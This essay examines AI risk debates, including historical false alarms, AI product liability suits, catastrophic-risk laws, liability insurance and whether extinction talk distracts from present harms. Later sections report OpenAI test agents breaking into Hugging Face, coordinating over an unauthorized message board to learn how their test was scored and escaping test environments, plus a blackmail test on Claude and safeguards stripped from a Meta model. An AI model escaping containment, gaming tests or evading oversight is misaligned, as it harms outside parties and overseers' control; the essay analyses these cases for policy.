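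Shariatmadari makes this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Thomas Malthus and Y2K as counter-examples. He adds that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He does not treat this record as a refutation, because someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right and everyone has a motive to disbelieve such warnings.

Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, which would keep most people poor and hungry. Over the next two centuries, farmers greatly increased their harvests, and birth rates fell in many countries. He wrongly assumed that a trend would continue when people could change it.

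Y2K is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some people conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since countries that prepared much less also had little trouble. Others reply that the fault was real and the repairs worked. Both views may be partly right, since programmers probably fixed some dangerous faults and many that would hardly have mattered. A successful precaution can look the same afterwards as an unnecessary one, so if governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people may have the same argument.

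Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Survivors would see only failed predictions whether the past dangers had been small or large. This also weakens Makrehchi's observation that societies eventually brought every earlier technological upheaval under control, although that observation still suggests that people can adapt to changes they survive.

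### Were the false alarms really false?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of missed warnings. All the case studies in the first volume, published in 2001, covered hazards that officials had failed to act on. The editors noticed the imbalance and invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but found none suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that they suggested Y2K and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea as cases to examine later.

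The second volume, published in 2013, included Hansen and Tickner's attempt to fill the gap. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. A few books, several of them by critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases. Hansen and Tickner then checked the scientific evidence on each. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The individual classifications in their chapter add up as follows:

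| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

A 1996 government assessment found that acid rain had damaged sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, although critics had said it did little or no harm to American forests. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions.

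This result depends partly on their definition. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. The chapter also draws on an earlier journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that this article had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

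The share of false alarms depends heavily on how they are counted. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which is under 5%. The share is 12.5% among only the cases classed as either real or false, and it would be 35% if the 11 unregulated alarms were added and all proved unfounded, which is unlikely. These figures don't measure the chance that a warning about AI is wrong, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that someone had already called false and did not sample warnings in general. Most of their cases also concern chemicals, food, medicines and disease, and none concerns a machine that might escape human control. The study is better evidence that critics of regulation often declare a danger imaginary too soon.

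The 1976 swine flu campaign is the most instructive of the four genuine false alarms. A new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, but the feared epidemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

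Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what officials knew and how many people might have died. That agrees with Price's principle, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. But a member of the advisory committee had suggested making and storing the vaccine until there was a clearer signal, which would have spared people the side effects. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the suggestion. AI policymakers face similar choices between preparing for a danger and acting as though it has already arrived.

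The saccharin case shows how laboratory evidence can mislead. In 1977 American officials required products containing the sweetener to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does so through a mechanism that isn't relevant to humans. There is similar doubt about whether the result of the blackmail test on Claude applies to real use. However, officials in 1977 had no way of knowing that people would differ from rats, whereas AI developers can at least repeat their tests under more realistic conditions.

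False alarms can also be harmful and slow to correct. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow the irradiation of spices until 1983, although the process kills dangerous bacteria. Hansen and Tickner discuss this case, which seems to conflict with their claim that mistaken regulation can be caught quickly. According to the publisher's summary of a book by the sociologist Mazur, false alarms also frighten people needlessly, damage regulators' credibility, and make it harder to deal with the next danger. Repeated warnings about AI that turn out to be wrong could therefore weaken a later one that is right.

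### What could tell a good warning from a bad one?

Mazur began with warnings instead of known disasters. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified. Since Lawless had compiled the list, Mazur could not select cases that supported his own conclusions. The best sign of a true warning was a reputable scientific source. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

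Mazur's result gives some weight to warnings from researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, and less to those from a campaigning nonprofit. But 31 health scares are a small sample, and rather different from warnings about AI. LeCun's scientific standing is similar to Hinton's, so a rule about reputable sources can't settle their disagreement. It is also unclear whether a forecast about superintelligence counts as conventional scientific work, as a study of rats does.

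Surveys of AI researchers do not settle the matter either. Shariatmadari cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. Among those who had thought a lot about the question, the median was 9%. Thinking about the danger may have made them more worried, or people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about it.

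Forecasts about pandemics had a firmer basis, and governments still neglected them. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a "very real threat" that a respiratory pathogen would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. If that preparation had prevented the economic losses, it would have been worth the money at an annual risk of 1 in 250, even without counting the deaths. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Voters may be partly responsible, because they tend to reward politicians more for disaster relief than for preparation.

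People who fear an AI catastrophe can fairly cite this as evidence that governments underprepare for rare disasters. It is weaker evidence that their own warning is correct. Epidemiologists could reason from the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, which had killed large numbers of people, but there has been no comparable series of AI catastrophes. Even with that record, epidemiologists could not say when the next pandemic would come, and flu experts had been wrong in 1976.

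### Examining how the harm would happen

Without such a record, people can still examine how a disaster would happen, as two writers argue in Breakthrough Journal. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about technology. They found that new dangers usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the plausible remedies are more readily available and less sweeping.

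A Breakthrough Journal article uses a 2025 study by the research organization RAND as an example of assumptions that need examining. The study tried to rule out ways that AI might cause extinction. According to the article, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although an exchange might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. RAND considered extinction through powerful greenhouse gases plausible because AI might be able to produce them secretly on a huge scale. The article objects that an AI able to take over that much industry could presumably also build more warheads. A single figure for the chance of extinction would have hidden this inconsistency in the assumptions. The article also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

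An attack with a pathogen designed by AI is a good candidate for this method. The attackers would need a workable design, the right materials and equipment, the skill to grow the pathogen, and a way to spread it. Doctors and public health officials would then try to contain the outbreak. Biologists can study how much AI helps at each stage, and governments can make several stages harder for attackers without settling whether superintelligence is possible. Better preparation for natural pandemics would also help contain the outbreak. Much the same applies to a cyberattack on a power grid, or to the chain of smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

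Breakthrough Journal also finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intend, in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It says every prominent incident involved models in training or under test, and that such tests can be useful in the way that test flights push a prototype aircraft to its limits. This is somewhat reassuring about products on sale, but less so about laboratories. Test pilots normally try to fly where a crash will not kill bystanders, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

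Yudkowsky answers demands for a detailed pathway by comparing a superintelligent opponent to a chess champion. An amateur can be confident of losing to the champion without being able to predict the champion's moves, and people might likewise expect to lose to a superintelligent opponent without knowing how it would win. We already know that chess champions exist and try to win, but the comparison works only if a superintelligent system is possible and would oppose people.

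## Do the two framings call for different laws?

Someone who prioritizes present harms can often rely on product liability, which makes a company pay after its product injures someone. Product liability helps little against a catastrophe, because the damage might exceed everything the company owns. The two framings therefore favour different laws, but only partly. Product liability also does little about discrimination, a standard present harm, and the newest laws on catastrophic risk mostly make companies disclose information that injured users would also want.

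### How a product liability case works

American states differ in the details, but a product liability case usually turns on four things:

- *Defect*: the maker designed the product badly, made a mistake in building it, or failed to warn people about a danger.
- *Causation*: the defect led to the injury. The maker may escape liability if the real cause was misuse that it could not have foreseen.
- *Injury*: someone suffered bodily harm or damage to property. Losing money is generally not enough by itself.
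- *Remedy*: the court awards compensation, and sometimes punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

Under strict liability, the maker has to pay even if it was careful. In practice, courts judging a design often ask whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

These rules suit some AI harms much better than others. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women causes no bodily harm and damages no property, so the women would normally sue under discrimination law. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money, the loss results partly from the criminal's choice, which can make it harder to hold the software's maker liable. The clearest cases so far concern chatbots and mental health. The lawyers' petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal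 details, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users as design defects that fostered dependency. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn of the risks.

### Garcia, Raine and the question of what a chatbot is

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.ai, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to one of the app's chatbots. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and responded inadequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. The company argued that a chatbot is a service, which product liability does not cover, and that the chatbot's messages are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed the claims about design and warnings to go ahead.

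Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence's side, says the ruling left the question open. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* suggests why both can seem right. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint was about features, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it was about the ideas in the messages. The ruling was also only preliminary. A trial might have gone further, but in January 2026 Garcia and the families in four other cases agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms.

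The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied that Raine had broken its terms of use and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it. The dispute is therefore largely about causation. Misuse is a weak defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and OpenAI could surely have foreseen that unhappy teenagers would confide in a chatbot. But the court would still have to decide what difference ChatGPT made to someone who was already at risk.

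On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case to eleven others so that they could be handled together before trial. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. The court paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a trial judge, and it did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument to a Florida federal court in October 2026, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If judges agree, injured people could still sue the company for negligence, but they would have to prove that it was careless.

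State governments are avoiding some of these difficulties by suing under consumer-protection law, which usually lets them act against misleading safety claims without proving that a defect injured a particular person. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's court, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) place these suits under consumer-protection law in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

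### What the social media verdicts add

The lawyers suing chatbot makers are borrowing an approach that worked against Meta and YouTube. In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe, New Mexico, reached verdicts against Meta. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports that the New Mexico jury awarded $375 million, and that a judge later added more than $500 million and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming one young plaintiff and awarded her millions of dollars. Meta is appealing both verdicts.

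The companies' main defence in Los Angeles was Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what content she saw. The judge rejected the free-speech defence for much the same reason.

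The line between design and content may be harder to draw for a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the words. This should weaken a defence based on Section 230, since the company is often not carrying someone else's post. But it may strengthen a free-speech defence, because a harmful design feature may consist largely of what the chatbot writes. A design claim can also fail because of the type of injury. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had designed its product to be addictive, because state law required a physical injury.

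Appeal courts have not yet decided these questions, and settlements give them fewer chances to do so. YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, a month before a scheduled trial, according to Patton's *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (2026). Meta settled on 30 October while lawyers were choosing the jury for the second Los Angeles trial. This left Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

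### The European Union counts software as a product

The European Union has legislated that software is a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, so OpenAI's argument would probably fail there. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

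The directive also makes claims easier to bring in several ways. A maker can be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, or for failing to supply a security update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the injured person has shown they are likely. Compensation covers medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of personal data as well as physical injury.

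But the directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims over many of the harms that Hanna and Bender listed, such as housing discrimination and wages lost to management software, therefore depend on other laws.

### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

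California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The AI must also have contributed in particular ways, for example by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely. Illinois legislators also considered catastrophic risk in SB 315.

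| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations | Much the same group |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
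| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for failing to follow the plan or for making false statements about the risks. The developer doesn't need permission to release a model, whereas a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Product liability has no equivalent requirement, because a model used only inside the company has usually injured nobody.

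Advance regulation can also address present harms. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for regulating AI as a technology, from research onwards, instead of application by application. They base their case on bias, fraud and loss of privacy as well as existential risk. In one of their examples, Meta trained a language model at an estimated cost of $5 million, with safeguards against dangerous requests. Researchers removed the safeguards for about $200, and the model then gave advice on recreating a deadly virus. If someone misused such a model, Meta could blame whoever had altered it, but a regulator could ask before release whether the safeguards would survive tampering.

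Colorado passed a law of this kind for present harms that required bias testing and disclosure to consumers when companies used AI. According to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), the state repealed it after industry pressure and legal challenges, and replaced it with a lighter disclosure rule that takes effect in 2027. So people who care mainly about discrimination cannot assume that existing law will protect them while legislators work on preventing catastrophes.

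### When the maker cannot pay

A victim receives only what the company, its insurers or another defendant can pay, whatever a court awards. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with Garcia. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each and hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the claims against it. Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that sale and a separate deal for Disney to pay $20 million for a technology licence. Both deals still needed a judge's approval in December.

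Garcia had also sued Google, which made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. A family that could sue only a bankrupt start-up would be in a much weaker position.

Limited assets also weaken a company's incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Society's average loss is $100 million a year. The owners can lose only their $2 billion, so their average loss is $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves that chance would save society an average of $50 million a year, but the owners only $1 million. Owners who cared only about money would not pay for it.

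Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $50 billion of insurance. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, a fair premium would be $50 million a year. If the insurer could verify the precaution, the premium would fall to $25 million. The developer would then spend $10 million to save $25 million.

The nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would insure a reactor for only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large American reactors to buy that much insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million. The industry later took over the government's share. By the mid-2020s each site carried about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident cost more, every operator would have to contribute up to about $165 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, about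 $16 billion would be available.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for the most advanced AI models. It would apply to events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and they would claim only from the developer. The law would cap the developer's total liability so that insurers could afford to cover it. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover, so they should receive more if the cap is well above what the company is worth and insurance covers the difference.

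Trout also expects insurers to make AI safer, because nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and recommend changes. The nuclear industry's own safety institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, which led to their dismissal.

An AI scheme would have fewer companies to draw on. If five developers had to split $16 billion equally, each would owe more than $3 billion. Insurers also understood reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI, and a premium based on a poor estimate of the danger gives developers the wrong incentive. Even nuclear cover can be far too small. The operator of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability under Japanese law but had to carry only 120 billion yen of cover. By 2016 the government expected compensation alone to cost about 7.9 trillion yen, more than 60 times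 as much, and the company had survived only with state support.

No scheme of this kind can compensate for extinction, and Trout limits his proposal to risks that someone could insure. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a modest injury in circumstances that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. These damages would reflect the greater danger and give companies a financial reason to avoid near misses.

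### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest near miss so far is probably the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were being tested. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had been using an unauthorized message board to communicate. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

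Each framing fits part of this incident. An existing system damaged a real company, and investigators could identify who had built it, which fits Melanie Mitchell's view that the problem was bad security. But the agents were being tested and Hugging Face was not a customer for them, so the damage did not come from a product in use. People who fear loss of control can point out that hundreds of agents acted together in a way their developer had not intended, and that the developer took a week to discover this. This is strong evidence that a company can fail to contain the systems it already has, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would seek power or resist correction, because these agents seem to have been trying to get information about a test, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew.

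Neither kind of law fits the incident well. Hugging Face could accuse OpenAI of negligence, but a product liability claim would be difficult because OpenAI had not put these agents on the market. The European directive would not help either, since only individuals can claim under it. SB 53 applies to unreleased models, but it makes loss of control reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also makes it reportable when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behavior met that test. A duty to report any serious escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt, would be simpler and give both sides of the debate over present harms and future risks better evidence.

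### Where the two approaches overlap and where they compete

Testing, incident reporting and outside audits are useful under both framings. When a company has to test its product and publish the results, an injured person can use those records to show that the company knew of a danger. Lawsuits can also uncover information that regulators never asked for. The Los Angeles Times reports that the judge in a case brought by a group of states against Meta ordered the company to hand over data connecting internal documents to particular people. Benesch describes a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would make large developers of advanced AI manage risks, report safety incidents and undergo audits. The proposal would go further on audits than SB 53, which has no general requirement for an outside audit.

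The two approaches cover different companies, and a legislature with time for only one AI law may have to choose between them. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant for the largest developers. Character Technologies had millions of users, but its assets were at most $100 million, so it was very unlikely to have had $500 million in revenue. Product liability applies to companies of any size, and it can cost them far more than the fines in the catastrophe laws, as Meta's losses in New Mexico show. However, a company cannot know in advance whether anyone will sue or what a jury will decide.

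Liability can also discourage openness. An engineer who reports a near miss may be writing evidence for a future plaintiff, so the company's lawyers may prefer a vague report or none. Confidential settlements can compensate a family while keeping other users from learning what went wrong. American aviation law offers a partial solution. People suing over a crash cannot use the accident board's conclusions about its cause in court, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let investigators explain an accident without deciding who should pay, and victims could still sue.

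## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms among the public, in the press, and among lawmakers and donors. People who read about extinction might worry less about fraud or biased software. Editors might give it space they would otherwise have given to those problems, and lawmakers and donors might spend limited time and money on it. These effects can occur separately. For example, voters may be as worried about deepfakes as before even though their representatives have stopped holding hearings on them. The best evidence concerns individual opinion, but critics such as Richards and colleagues worry mainly about laws and research money.

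### Three experiments on individual opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

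In each study, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1 they rated its capability, meaning how likely they thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be able to. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and about its impact if it happened. Study 3 included all three ratings. The main effects of reading the extinction headlines were:

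| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
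| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects existed, an unadjusted threshold of 0.05 would still produce three or four false positives on average.

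The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harms were also increases, although only the one from Study 1 was clearly more than chance. The seventh, the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points. Distraction would produce a fall like this, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

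Study 3 found a small rise instead. Its p-value implies the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. Study 2's result may have been due to chance, but half its participants were British, and the table doesn't show whether Britons reacted differently.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. This is a fair summary, but their title makes the stronger claim that such narratives "do not distract", and some readers treated the study as definitive. It tested one exposure to five headlines, whereas real coverage can go on for months. The survey also asked everyone about immediate harms, which would have reminded them of problems they might otherwise have stopped thinking about. Nor do the ratings capture competition for a legislature's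 limited time, since people can raise all their ratings at once.

The finding that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms also needs qualifying. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone can think extinction is unlikely and still want governments to make preventing it a priority, as Price does.

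Headlines about present harms might also reduce concern about catastrophe. The experiments could test this, because one group read only such headlines, but the main article gives no estimate of the effect. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can calculate it. It may differ from the effect of catastrophe headlines on concern about present harms.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) interprets the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both views could be right, because an agenda can leave out a problem that the public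 still worries about.

### What the news covered

Before ChatGPT, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal paid more attention to AI's everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) bases this finding on 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022. The number of articles about AI in these newspapers rose sharply in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement.

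*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a study of English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. It found 16,312 such articles, many of which fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of articles | Typical subjects |
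|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, effects on mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, harassment |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, use of water |

Existential risk was a small part of the coverage, discussed in fewer than 3% of the nearly 43,000 articles on AI that the model started with. Critics can point to the last row, which shows that existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage, one of the harms Bender says the companies want people to look away from. But editors may have neglected environmental damage because they find it dull, and the figures don't show that extinction stories took its place.

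These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with their own on a sample of about 1,000 items and judged that it had put nearly 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also had to leave out most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same team, covers six countries. About 20% of the American articles on negative effects dealt with AI safety, failures and limitations, a category that includes both extinction and chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break. Within this category, right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable products. But right-leaning outlets also had the highest share of articles on discrimination and toxic content, at 36.1%, compared with 24.9% for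 left-leaning outlets. Some of those articles were complaints about bias against conservatives rather than the kind of discrimination Hanna and Bender had in mind.

All these shares combine almost three years of news, so they cannot show whether coverage of biased software fell when extinction made headlines in the spring of 2023. Researchers would need to compare coverage of the two subjects month by month and allow for the overall growth in AI news. They would also need to consider prominence, since a front-page warning and a short item in the business section each count as one article.

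Stories about present harms and stories about extinction also compete with favourable coverage of AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that journalists evaluated AI favourably and treated it as an economic story. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classified 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. Someone who wants more reporting on either kind of harm might gain more space by replacing stories about product announcements than by replacing stories about the other kind.

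### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the post had more than 115 million views, and that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

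In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the summer's break-ins by OpenAI agents had received only "a smattering of headlines", "orders of magnitude" less attention than Coxon later drew. They think the media elevate existential risk above better-supported concerns. They say the break-ins drew less attention because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction frightens everyone. Researchers worried about safety were also eager to talk to journalists once they had a newsworthy event.

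The general claim is plausible. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* also describes earlier developments as worrying but unable to capture the world's attention "on their own". But "orders of magnitude" would mean at least a hundred times as much attention, and there seems to be no published count of articles or viewers that compares the two stories. The 115 million views do not settle the question, because no single post about the break-ins provides a figure to compare them with.

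Polling gives some indirect support. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that AI's importance to voters, relative to other issues, had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. That year should have included the first reports of the break-ins. But AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of people call AI or computer technology the most important problem. So AI stayed well down most voters' lists even after a story that reached tens of millions of people.

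The resignation also led journalists back to the break-ins. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026) begins with Coxon and then describes at length how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments over several months. The agents took on different roles and passed information to later agents. NPR also reports that outside researchers had found further incidents, which they said the company knew about but had kept quiet. In this case, a warning about extinction drew more attention to an actual safety failure.

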